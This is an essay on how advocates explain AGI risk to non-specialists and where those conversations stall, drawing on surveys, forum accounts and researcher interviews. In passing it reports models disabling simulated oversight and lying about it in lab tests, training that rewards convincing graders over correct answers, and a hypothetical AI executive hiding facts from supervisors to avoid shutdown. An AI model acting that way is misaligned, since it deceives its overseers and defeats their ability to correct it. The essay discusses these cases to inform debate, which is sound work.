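# Explaining AGI risk to educated non-specialists: what persuades and where conversations stall

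## The argument, the audience and what counts as success

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Some computer scientists, company heads and campaigners think that building such systems could end in catastrophe, and they have tried to explain why to people outside the field, including friends, lawmakers, lecture audiences and survey respondents. Some of them kept records of how it went. These records are uneven and sometimes conflict, partly because the people who kept them wanted different things from their listeners and measured different things afterwards.

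The audience is educated people with no technical training in AI, such as lawyers, doctors and members of parliament. They can follow an argument, but they have no reason to know how developers make a chatbot or what specialists mean by some ordinary-looking words.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. A world in which everyone survives but nobody has any say in that future would count. Alignment is an AI system's tendency to use its abilities as people intend; a misaligned system tends to act against those intentions. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how people may cede control passively or AI systems may actively undermine the measures that restrain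 them.

### The argument in four steps

Advocates put the case in many ways, but the standard version runs like this:

1. Companies are building very capable AI systems and intend to build more capable ones.
2. Developers train these systems; they do not program them line by line.
3. A trained system may pursue aims that nobody intended.
4. If the system is capable enough, people may be unable to correct it.

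Evidence about AI capability goes out of date quickly. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. As of December 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. Methods for aligning and monitoring these systems remain imperfect.

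The point about training answers the obvious question of why developers can't just tell the machine not to misbehave. An AI model is a network of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, an algorithm shows the network an enormous number of examples and adjusts the connections a little when the output is wrong. Engineers don't write the rules that result, so they can't fix bad behaviour by finding and deleting a line of code. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers cannot fully predict or control which behaviours will emerge.

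Unintended aims can arise in at least two ways. Developers may reward something close, but not identical, to what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, without making the answers right more often. Training examples may also fit more than one lesson. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Aim" here is shorthand for a pattern of behaviour. The argument doesn't require an AI system to want anything or be conscious, though a listener may assume that it does.

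Whether people could correct such a system depends on its abilities, its tendency to use them against human control, and what its owners have connected it to. A customer service chatbot has fewer opportunities to resist correction than an agent with broad access to a data centre. In some laboratory tests, models that researchers told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight mechanisms and made false statements about it when confronted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats findings of this kind as evidence about component abilities, not as proof that current systems could cause a full loss of control. In February, Bengio and colleagues reached a similar judgement, partly because agents failed at long tasks, but that evidence has since weakened.

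The steps in the argument are not equally well supported. Anyone can check that companies build capable AI systems and that they do so by training them. But experts disagree about the forecasts that a future system will have unwanted aims serious enough to matter and that people will fail to stop it. Some sceptics think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, and others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

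A lay listener may get stuck earlier. Advocates use the term inferential distance for the number of steps between what a listener already accepts and the speaker's claim, and here the distance can be long. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They found three ongoing disputes: whether engineers design AI from the top down or its abilities emerge from scale, whether an AI system is a passive tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow development down or speed it up. The four-step argument implicitly requires a position on the first two. Someone who is sure that AI is a tool, like a spreadsheet, can understand every sentence about unintended aims and still find the idea absurd.

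People often reduce the dispute to P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a similar catastrophe. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has put his below 0.01%; Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts his above 95%. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, researchers' median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%, because a minority gave high figures. These numbers are hard to compare because one person may mean literal extinction this century, while another counts any permanent loss of human power and assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. An outsider also can't tell from the number why someone holds that view.

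### Where a speaker can begin

Framing is the choice of which aspect of a subject to put first and how to word it. For AI, there are broadly three options: leading with capability (what AI can do), usefulness (what it does for the listener) or safety (what could go wrong).

Each opening leaves a different part of the argument still to be made. A striking demonstration of capability supports only the claim that companies are building powerful systems. It can amaze listeners without helping them understand whether anyone could correct such a system. Usefulness is not part of the argument. It may still matter because it gives listeners first-hand contact with the technology, though it may equally give them a reason to want more of it. A speaker who opens with safety addresses the main concern immediately but risks losing anyone who thinks the systems are feeble. The speaker also has to decide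 which harms to start with, since safety covers a range from present or near-term harms, such as lost jobs or damage to children, to extinction.

### What a speaker may want

"Did it persuade them?" is too vague a question to settle anything. At least six outcomes hide inside it.

| Outcome | What it means | A sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The listener keeps listening or reading | They stay to the end, or open the article |
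| Understanding | The listener can follow the steps | They can name the step they doubt |
| Belief | The listener thinks the risk real, or likelier than before | They give a higher probability |
| Priority (salience) | The listener ranks the issue high among important problems | They bring up AI unprompted |
| Action (mobilisation) | The listener does something at some cost | They sign a petition or write to a representative |
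| Ability to repeat | The listener can pass the argument on | They explain it to a third person |

Different measures of success can move in opposite directions, and the clearest demonstration comes from climate change. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven interventions or to a control text. An exercise designed to arouse negative emotion raised willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, the largest gain of any intervention on that outcome. The same exercise appeared to reduce tree planting, which participants could bring about by completing up to eight pages of a tedious number-screening task. Survey fatigue may explain part of the drop, since the interventions that lowered planting were also the longest, but adjusting for time did not eliminate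 the drop for every intervention. Among people who started out sceptical or unsure, the negative-emotion exercise also seemed to lower support for climate policy.

Whether people can repeat an argument gets less scrutiny than whether they believe it, although an idea needs to be repeated to spread. Shorter arguments are easier to repeat but explain less. *Simpler explanations of AGI risk*, an advocate's template for conversations, offers a two-sentence version, which says that people are going to make AI smarter than themselves and that by default it will treat people as people have treated the species they accidentally wiped out. Almost anyone could remember and repeat that. But it leaves out training and unintended aims, so someone who repeats it will have little to say when a friend asks why a machine would do that.

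### The 2023 statement on extinction

The best-known short message on the subject is a single sentence released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by the time of release, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, also signed. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

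Researchers and campaigners have since reused the sentence, but it contains none of the four steps and gives no probability. Someone with a p(doom) of 1% could consistently sign it, believing that a 1% chance of extinction deserves a great deal of effort. The stated purpose of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is to open up discussion and make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts take the most severe risks seriously. In the table's terms, the organisers were seeking attention, and some belief based on the experts' authority, rather than trying to explain anything.

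Even a one-sentence statement can change when it is retold. The press release's headline described a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside reducing the risk of nuclear war, which is a claim about how much effort the danger deserves rather than how large it is.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The least formal evidence is the practitioner's report, in which someone who has had many conversations writes down what seemed to work. These reports are good evidence of what people said, and no other source captures the actual words, the objections and the moment a listener's face went blank. They are weak evidence of what changed people's minds, because the author chose the listeners, remembers some talks better than others, and cannot know how the same person would have responded to a different opening. Experience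 may not make practitioners better at judging what persuades. Joshua Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, and his coauthors asked political professionals and members of the public to predict the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues, and the professionals did no better, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). But in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, a forecasting study with 1,034 participants, academics and behavioural science practitioners predicted the effects of public-health messages more accurately than lay people did, although all the groups expected larger effects than the messages had.

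A pre/post survey asks the same people the same questions before and after an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports one from a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Unlike a single survey, this method records how individuals' answers change. But it usually has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the talk from the effects of answering the questions twice or wanting to please the hosts. The audience also chose to attend. And if the organizers give the second questionnaire right after the talk, they don't learn what the audience thinks a month later.

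Randomised experiments deal with the comparison problem. Chance decides who sees which message, so with enough participants a difference between the groups must come from the message. The number needed can be large. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 advertising experiments with over 500,000 respondents, an average of more than 3,000 per experiment. A good experiment also measures several outcomes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports one in which a conversation with a persuasive chatbot made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, but only 6.1 points more likely to direct charity earnings to the organisation behind it. Their average support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations, a small shift, so measuring attitudes alone would have missed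 the effects on behaviour. The method's weakness is its setting. Participants read what the researcher puts in front of them, whereas outside a survey most people would scroll past. An experiment can therefore show that a message persuades those who read it without showing whether anyone would choose to read it.

MaxDiff is a survey method in which people repeatedly pick the best and the worst of a few messages. It ranks many messages at modest cost, but the ranking is relative, so even the top message may be weak. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* cites earlier research in which liking a message and being persuaded by it often went together, but making people view a message more favourably did not necessarily shift their attitudes. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, participants in pre-tests early in the COVID-19 pandemic rated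 several messages as more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then ran experiments on four messages, and across three studies none consistently beat a standard public-health notice at raising people's intention to comply. Those pre-tests used ratings instead of MaxDiff, but the same caution applies to any method that asks people which message they find convincing.

National polls give up detail for breadth. With a sample that resembles the population, a pollster can estimate how many people hold a view, and can track it over time by repeating the question. What the answer means depends heavily on the wording. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports broad support for regulation in seven countries, based on a question that asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agree that AI requires regulation. A respondent can choose 7 without seeing AI as a priority. To measure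 priority, a pollster has to ask people to weigh AI against prices, health care and their other concerns. Polls are also poor guides to cause. In the same survey, people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation. Teaching people about AI might therefore raise support, but it is also possible that people who were already worried about AI chose to read up on it.

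## Private conversations, and why they drift into theory

People rarely record private conversations about AI risk, so the evidence comes from advocates who wrote up theirs afterwards, mostly on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two internet forums where many readers already share their worry. Some of these advocates say the case is easy to make, while others have lost patience with their friends. They were talking to different people and started their explanations at different points.

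### Starting from problems people already accept

Aryeh Englander, who works at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, says he gets almost no pushback when he explains AGI risk. He talks mostly to engineers on military, space and public-health projects, and he opens with faults they know from their own work. A system may follow its instructions literally but miss their purpose, cause side effects, break down in unfamiliar conditions, or be hard to test because nobody can tell how it reaches its answers. Competition also tempts everyone to cut corners. Near the end he adds that the same faults could be catastrophic in far more powerful systems, a conclusion some listeners reach before he states it.

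He then raises the counterarguments himself. He might mention the view that nobody would be stupid enough to deploy a powerful system without proper safeguards, and his listeners look incredulous and say they have seen that film. This probably helps his case more than his own rebuttal would, because nobody has had to concede anything. If the listeners don't reject the objection, he answers it, and by then they know he has considered the case against his view.

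Englander's rare failures came when he led with the long-term future, or when the listener already knew the philosophical version of the argument and had a reply ready, such as not being a utilitarian. He is cautious about his success because he was usually asking for more work on the safety of today's systems, which is a smaller request than asking people to believe that extinction is possible. His engineers also knew that their customers won't deploy a system they can't trust, and he suspects that machine-learning researchers at a commercial start-up would be much harder to persuade.

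One reader of Englander's account had also found that people agreed easily, but knew of nobody who had acted differently as a result, apart from people who were already committed. Englander replied that he had seen people take more interest in joining safety projects. Another reader worried that a company might set up a team to fix a small present-day fault and then feel entitled to take bigger risks elsewhere. Nobody had followed up with the listeners, so the account is decent evidence that Englander's opening holds people's attention and gets them to agree during the conversation, but little evidence about whether they acted on it afterward.

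In *Effective AI Outreach* (2025), Noah Wilson describes having a harder time with friends and family. They know roughly what AI is, and some occasionally use a chatbot, but he struggled to get them to treat catastrophe as a real possibility. Two objections kept coming up. The first was that people always panic about new technology, from the printing press to the internet, and the disaster never comes. It helped somewhat to answer that no law of nature guarantees humanity will survive, and that worldwide concern helped keep nuclear technology in check. The second objection was that a machine has no desires and so no reason to turn on anyone. Wilson often did well answering this with theory, explaining that staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal, or describing systems that had followed an instruction too literally.

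Wilson also ran a small study in which he gave 100 people in the United States one of four short texts and asked whether it had changed how concerned they were. They spent about three minutes on the exercise, and 79% said they were at least slightly more concerned. That figure probably overstates the texts' effect, because the answer scale had three options for more concern and only one for less, there was no comparison group, and 20 of the 100 were his own friends and family. A story about people gradually losing control raised concern most, and an explanation of how AI could pursue goals too literally raised it least. That would fit the idea that theory persuades less than narrative, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

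### Short versions

Seth Herd's template, *Simpler explanations of AGI risk*, starts with the conclusion. After the two sentences about people making something smarter than themselves, Herd notes that the speaker may be able to stop, because some listeners find the danger obvious. If they want more, the speaker adds that future AI will be less like a tool and more like a new species, that nobody knows how soon it will arrive, and that nobody has a convincing plan for making it kind. Herd wrote this when GPT-4 was the leading model, and his remark that all AI so far has been tools needs revising now that agents carry out long tasks on their own.

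Most of Herd's advice is about manner. Arguing and condescension both make listeners search for counterarguments, and condescension is an easy mistake because the speaker has had the conversation many times and the listener hasn't. Herd advises staying out of details, such as what "smarter" means. If the conversation goes there, he would return to the main point by asking whether anyone can be sure that something smarter than people won't outsmart them. He also advises against seeking agreement on the spot, since people change their own minds over time. That may well be right, but a speaker who follows this advice won't find out whether the template worked.

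A LessWrong guide to one-to-one conversations focuses more on the listener. It recommends guessing what the other person hasn't yet heard and revising that guess throughout. The speaker should answer the question the listener asked, even if a related one seems more interesting, and should treat repetition as a warning, since someone making the same point for the third time has probably misjudged what the listener doubts. The guide also recommends being blunt about one's fears and open about what one doesn't know. This advice is sensible, but it assumes that a clever person who doubts the danger must be missing some fact or inference. Plenty of doubters know the facts and expect engineers to catch dangerous behaviour in time. A speaker who keeps looking for a gap in their knowledge or reasoning may never notice that the disagreement is about a forecast.

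Shortening an argument can also make it harder to follow. *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* (2024), whose title refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, criticizes several failed attempts. A poster for PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, explained AGI by contrasting it with a chess program. The critic's partner thought it meant that an AGI is an AI that makes a chess AI. The designer had kept a true detail but lost the main point, which is that an AGI can do many different tasks. Another text had an orangutan using a stick to "control juice" while humans control the orangutan, but few people outside AI-risk circles use "control" that way. A third summary packed so many ideas into one line that a newcomer could know every word and still not understand the sentence.

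The critic's rewrites are longer and plainer. One asks whether chimpanzees are better off because a more intelligent species exists, instead of whether orangutans should have invented humans. One reader preferred the orangutans, and another thought nobody can learn anything about AI from a comparison with apes. The critic also suggests a test that doesn't depend on taste, which is to imagine asking the listener to explain the argument back and work out what they would have to say to show they had understood. A drama teacher who read the rewrites guessed that about ten of the hundred or so people they regularly deal with would follow them, given twenty seconds of attention. If so, a text that seems simple on a forum may still be too hard for most people.

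### Strangers on doorsteps and street corners

Strangers owe the speaker less than friends do and can walk away. *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* (2026) is a canvasser's account of about five shifts in New York for Alex Bores, a candidate in a Democratic congressional primary. About 90% of the voters had the full conversation about AI. The canvasser had spent some 160 hours on various campaigns since 2020 and had never seen an issue hold people's attention like that. The canvasser used mild wording, saying that people could lose control of AI and that the companies don't know how it works and are going too fast. Voters weren't asked to rank extinction above unemployment.

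A commenter objected that voters understand "loss of control" differently from the canvasser. Employers, governments and large companies already use AI in ways that ordinary people can't influence, and a voter may agree that this is bad without thinking of a machine that resists correction. The canvasser was content with shared alarm, which is enough for an election but is weak evidence that voters accept the argument about AGI. The canvasser's count of persuasive conversations also relied partly on their own estimate of how much each voter's view had changed.

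The ambiguity is easier to see when someone writes the answers down. For *101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI*, an amateur pollster and two friends questioned 101 people in New York and New Jersey, about half of them by ringing doorbells. Of the 96 who gave an opinion on superhuman AI, only two wanted companies to develop it under current rules or as fast as possible. Another question asked whether people would be more likely to vote for a politician who supported "limits on developing more powerful AI". Some who hated AI said they would be much less likely, apparently because they noticed "more powerful AI" but missed "limits". An earlier wording used "controls", which at least one person took to mean that politicians would get control of the AI systems. A few people had never heard of AI, and the example of self-driving cars often helped. A speaker can't count on listeners to keep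 four steps of an argument in mind when some miss a word like "limits" in a single sentence.

*Recap of my last month of AI street interviews* (2026) describes a trip by bicycle and train from Chicago to Berkeley. Few of the people interviewed knew what the latest systems could do, but most were ready to believe that AI would overtake people, and they found the prospect frightening when asked what would happen then. The idea of extinction upset them far less than that of a world in which machines do everything, everybody is comfortable and nobody is needed. Many also brought up the water that data centres use, but when the interviewer told them that this wasn't a huge concern, they mostly accepted it and moved on. People who give up a worry that readily because an interviewer tells them to may also be going along with the interviewer when they accept a new one.

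PauseAI's *Flyering Guide* tells volunteers to inform passers-by rather than persuade them, and warns that mentioning extinction at the start can put people off. It recommends saying that they want to close the gap between what experts say about AI and what most people know. If a passer-by has a different worry about AI, the volunteer should build on it rather than correct it. But for street tables, PauseAI suggests a sign reading "AI could lead to human extinction. Change my mind." The two approaches suit different purposes, since a leaflet has to reach people who weren't looking for a conversation and a sign draws those who want one. The flyering guide also says that more people refuse a leaflet than take one, and that a sign lets uninterested people steer clear. Volunteers who judge the public by those who stop will therefore overestimate how receptive it is.

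### How a conversation drifts

Most of these speakers try to avoid theory, but many drift into it anyway. Yudkowsky described the underlying problem in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007). When a listener looks blank, the explainer goes back one step in the argument, but the listener needs two or more. Without the missing steps the claim sounds mad, and a speaker who treats it as obvious sounds arrogant. In Yudkowsky's example, a biologist defends evolution as the simplest explanation. This persuades a physicist, but someone who never learned why scientists prize simplicity wonders why the biologist thinks it settles anything. Yudkowsky traces this habit of explaining too little to small prehistoric bands in which everyone shared the same background knowledge. That origin is speculative, but the observation doesn't depend on it.

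In conversations about AI, speakers often skip steps by using ordinary words without explaining them. "Smarter than us" sounds like one plain claim, but the speaker means a system that can plan and act across many fields, while the listener may be picturing a quiz champion. The listener asks what the word means, and the speaker's definition contains more words that need explaining. After a few exchanges they are discussing philosophy, though neither meant to change the subject.

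#### Intelligence, goals and consciousness

The word "intelligence" causes trouble even among experts. When the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell debated existential risk on the Munk Debates podcast, they spent a significant part of the time on the term, according to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*. Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions. The definition matters because, if understanding brought obedience with it, the argument's step about unintended aims would fail. The natural reply is that a system could understand what people want and still do something else, as a swindler does.

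Many disputes about the word "intelligence" have less at stake. Hargadon (2026) defines intelligence as the ability to model a world and act effectively toward goals in it. He finds that people who deny that AI is intelligent usually mean that it isn't conscious, doesn't understand, or has no inner life. A speaker can often avoid the problem by naming what the system does, such as writing working software. Definitions can also favour the speaker unfairly. *On thinking about AI risks concretely* raises this complaint about Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence as, roughly, the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment. Because that definition makes power part of intelligence, it rules out in advance a sceptic's view that practical obstacles would slow down even a brilliant machine.

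*AI as a natural disaster* describes how talk of an AI system's goals usually turns to theory. The speaker mentions a malignant or deceptive AI, and the listener wonders why it would want to kill anyone, thinks of Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and decides that a real machine would have no reason to hate people. The speaker then has to explain that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal and that very different goals can require the same dangerous intermediate steps. The post proposes establishing first that great ability is dangerous in itself, so that the burden of proof falls on whoever says the system is safe. But it makes this point with an infinite library and a Book of Death, which is still theoretical. A commenter thought the effort unnecessary, because most people immediately see that building something much smarter than humans without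 being sure of its motives is a bad idea.

Consciousness is the hardest of the three subjects to leave once it has come up. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander says he hates discussing it. His arguments about it usually end with him accusing people of being philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave like humans but have no experiences, and with the other people getting angry. Since the risk argument doesn't depend on consciousness, a speaker can decline to discuss it. In an online answer, *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compare consciousness to blood, which is essential to a human arm but not to a robot arm.

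#### "How exactly would it kill us?"

A listener who accepts the vocabulary may ask how AI would cause a disaster. *Meta alignment communication wack a mole* explains why the two usual answers go badly. The speaker can say that nobody can predict the plan of something much smarter than people, which is consistent but sounds like a cop-out to a sceptic. Or the speaker can describe a scenario, such as an AI system that tricks a laboratory worker into making a dangerous protein. Reasonable people then propose a fix, in this case stricter rules for laboratories, and feel they have solved the problem. The speaker can add that the scenario is only one of many, but that caveat is the first thing cut from a short video clip.

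Advocates often use the analogy of a beginner playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. The beginner can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. The analogy understates the danger, because chess has fixed rules and a known aim, whereas a superintelligent system might do things that nobody had thought possible, for purposes that nobody knows. But a listener may equally think that it overstates what cleverness can do, because plans in the physical world face practical obstacles that don't exist on a chessboard. Debating the analogy takes the conversation away from AI.

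One commenter on *On thinking about AI risks concretely* refuses to describe scenarios because more people might start thinking about them and the text might end up in the training data of future AI models. Someone who already doubts the danger is likely to hear this as another evasion.

#### Reasoning from a premise one rejects

Sometimes the listener never accepts the danger and continues the conversation out of kindness. Olle Häggström (2025), a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology, describes this happening repeatedly in his blog, *Crunch Time for Humanity*. A friend asks what he has been working on, he gives a bleak answer, and the friend becomes sympathetic. The sympathy annoys him because the friend thinks Häggström's state of mind is the only problem to discuss.

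Häggström has tried several responses when a conversation drifts into theory. Changing the subject avoids an argument but loses the chance to discuss the risk. Moving on to what governments could do raises good questions about China, Donald Trump and market forces, but a friend who doesn't believe in the danger has no reason to help answer them and can easily win by playing devil's advocate. He has also told friends that they are talking past each other, and at least once the conversation turned sour.

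In a later comment, Häggström says that the friction may come mostly from condescension, which he thinks is nearly unavoidable when someone reasons from a premise they reject. He imagines himself in the friend's place, with a devout person who fears that a sibling will go to hell for a same-sex relationship and wants advice on those terms, and he doubts that he could respond without condescending. So he would rather discuss whether the danger is real than what follows if it is. His account is also a reason for caution about other advocates' reports, since another advocate might have recorded that these kind and attentive friends accepted the point.

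#### Paperclips and nanotechnology

Some standard examples make this worse. In the best-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. This put off even a newcomer to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, who had gone looking for the argument about AI risk. The newcomer found this example first, along with the idea of a sudden explosion of machine intelligence, decided it was stupid and stopped reading. Nanotechnology, in the form of tiny machines that copy themselves, has a similar effect, because the listener has to accept a second improbable technology to believe in the danger of the first.

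Fiction doesn't always hurt, however. Englander's listeners cited a film in support of his argument, and most of the people on the street interviewer's trip who thought extinction possible had got the idea from science fiction. A speaker can start from a film's picture of machines turning on humans, or spend ten minutes steering the conversation away from it. People seem to be put off when the speaker plainly takes for granted an example they have never met.

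### The same lunch twice

In an invented example, Anna, who follows AI closely, tells Martin, a solicitor, over lunch that companies are trying to build AI smarter than people and that it could end very badly. "Smarter in what sense?" he asks. "It doesn't understand a word it says." Anna replies that intelligence just means being able to achieve goals. Martin points out that a thermostat achieves a goal. She says she means all sorts of goals, in all sorts of situations. "But AI hasn't got any goals," he says. "You have to want something to have a goal, and you have to be conscious to want something." Anna says that consciousness is irrelevant. Martin, who did a year of philosophy, disagrees, and they argue about it for the rest of lunch.

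Nothing Anna says is foolish, but in each answer she is defending the use of a word, and neither of them could settle the disagreement by looking at anything an AI system does.

Suppose instead that Anna changes course when the thermostat comes up. "Forget whether it's intelligent," she says. "Would you let it write to your clients without reading the letters first?" Martin says certainly not, because it makes up cases. Anna asks why the company doesn't just take out the part that makes things up, and he supposes they haven't got round to it. She tells him there is no such part, because nobody wrote the rules. The developers train the system on examples and then test what it does. Martin says they should train it better. Anna says they try, but they can only reward what they can check, and in one experiment the system got better at convincing the people who marked its answers without getting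 more of them right. Martin says he has had trainees like that. "Now give the trainee the passwords to the client account," says Anna, "and let them write more letters a day than anyone can read." Martin says somebody would notice. She asks who. He suggests the accounts department, then the bank.

Martin hasn't conceded anything about extinction. But he and Anna have covered training and unintended aims, using an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, and they now disagree, as experts do, about whether people would catch a system with such aims in time. It helped that Anna asked about work Martin knows better than she does. The method has a drawback, though, because an example about a raided client account doesn't explain how AI could cause human extinction. If Martin asks how one leads to the other, Anna will need to give the rest of the argument, and he could fairly feel misled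 if she acted as though she already had.

### Listeners who want the mechanism

Some listeners ask that question early, and they distrust a speaker who dodges it. One of Englander's readers put the sceptic's case. Faults in present systems are what anyone would expect in a young field, so why would they kill everyone when engineers could fix them along the way? The reader thought that an answer has to involve systems with aims of their own, and reasons to expect developers to fail to correct them. Englander didn't dispute this. He raises the objection himself, after the familiar examples, when his listeners have some reason to trust him. His method postpones the theory but doesn't avoid it if a listener insists.

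*On thinking about AI risks concretely* makes a stronger case for detail. Someone who asks "ok, but how exactly?" is often told that the method doesn't matter because everyone dies anyway, and anyone who finds a hole in a scenario is told they have missed the point. But if the likeliest routes run through engineered diseases, starvation or missiles, people could study those routes and make them harder. Some worry that this leads to endless patching, since blocking one route leaves others open. One patch is indeed not enough, but that is a poor reason to dismiss a listener who has just offered to help.

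Advocates sometimes cause the drift into theory themselves. One described a long discussion with an open-minded philosophy professor who had many doubts. Some concerned moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, which a clever enough machine might presumably discover. They never resolved the question, and the advocate later realised that the risk argument could have been made without it and that their own eagerness to debate morality had prolonged the discussion. The professor ended up taking the danger somewhat seriously but wasn't very worried, because he had spent his career among people trying to convince him of strange things. Another clever argument won't overcome that wariness, which is reasonable for anyone who can't check such arguments on the spot.

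A version of the argument that kept the mechanism but dropped the exotic parts eventually persuaded the newcomer who had dismissed paperclips. Its only premises were that computers are fast, can store enormous amounts of information and might plan better than people do. Most people already accept the first two from their own experience, and the third is easier to accept once they remember that computers beat the best human players at chess and Go. The blogger who wrote that version explained that premises have to be more plausible than the conclusion they support, and that for many people nanotechnology fails that test.

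## Recorded interviews with sceptics and machine-learning researchers

A speaker who writes up a conversation from memory can easily forget when the listener stopped agreeing. Two people who interviewed doubters in 2022 kept better records, and a survey published in 2025 covered some of the same objections with a new group of AI experts. The 2022 interviews took place before ChatGPT came out, and some of what the interviewees said about the limits of AI now looks wrong. The interviews are still some of the best evidence of where educated people stop agreeing with the argument.

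### Researchers who were new to the argument

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022 and published the results on a website, *Interviews*. Of these, 92 had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and the other five were recommended. They built models themselves, so Gates could skip explaining how training works, but the argument that AI could be dangerous was often new to them. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022), most of the conference authors hadn't thought much about the world fifty or more years ahead.

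Gates's *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022) shows how Gates approached the subject gradually. Gates first asked about the researcher's own work and motives, then about what excited and worried them about AI, and then about life in fifty years or more. Gates then loosely described AGI as a system that could replace people in all current jobs, and asked whether and when it would exist.

In the standard script, Gates then described an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or running out of money. Nobody knows how to express such wishes precisely in mathematics, so Gates first argued that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. In the second argument, the AI chief executive notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, so it starts to prevent shutdown, for instance by leaving awkward facts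 out of the memo its human supervisors read before approving a plan. Specialists call this instrumental convergence, because almost any goal can lead to it.

Three-quarters of the researchers said at some point that AGI would happen. Of those, about a third expected it within 50 years and 40% expected it in 50 to 200 years. The first argument was accepted by 55 of the 95 researchers who gave a view on it, and the second by 55 of 91. These counts are generous because they include anyone who called the argument valid at any point. Among the academics who gave a view on both arguments, 44% accepted both.

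Many who rejected the first argument thought that researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, that testing would catch faults before release, or that nobody would choose an objective that led to disaster. Some pointed out that people don't reliably do what others intend either, and some said that alignment needn't be perfect. The most common replies to the second argument were that developers wouldn't design an objective that gave a system reason to resist, and that people or other AI systems would be watching it. Seventeen researchers were more worried about people misusing AI, and eleven thought other large-scale dangers were worse.

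*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) describes expecting AGI as "approximately a prerequisite" for worrying about it, but many researchers who expected AGI still rejected at least one of the two arguments. Disbelief in AGI was not always firm. Of the 30 people who said at some point that it would never happen, nine also gave a date for it. In the four transcripts that the analysts checked, they gave the date after saying it would never happen.

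#### Did the conversations last?

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Just over half (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. That is a lot for a 40-to-60-minute conversation with a stranger. But the question about beliefs covered changes in either direction, so someone who came away surer that the danger was overblown could truthfully have answered yes. Researchers who had never accepted the first argument were more likely to report a lasting effect than those who had.

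Gates looked for ways to predict which interviews would have a lasting effect. Neither a researcher's forecast for AGI nor their sympathy with the arguments helped. The best predictor was whether researchers said, when asked, that they had changed their mind about something during the interview, which had a correlation of 0.49 with reporting a lasting effect months later. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their mind, so the question may be less predictive for hostile listeners. None of the 12 people who reported new actions had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview, so a speaker who judges success by listeners' enthusiasm at the time may pick out the wrong people.

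Gates also thinks the relationship between the two people mattered separately from the arguments, as it does in therapy. It probably helped that Gates was friendly, knew the field and had a post at Stanford. Established researchers needed more dialogue than younger people because they had to fit the new ideas into a worldview they had already worked out.

The percentages are rough. Gates recalls that usually fewer than one in twenty of the invited conference authors replied, and those who did were probably more sociable than their colleagues or more interested in the payment. Gates didn't ask everyone every question, and one person categorised most of the answers without a systematic second check.

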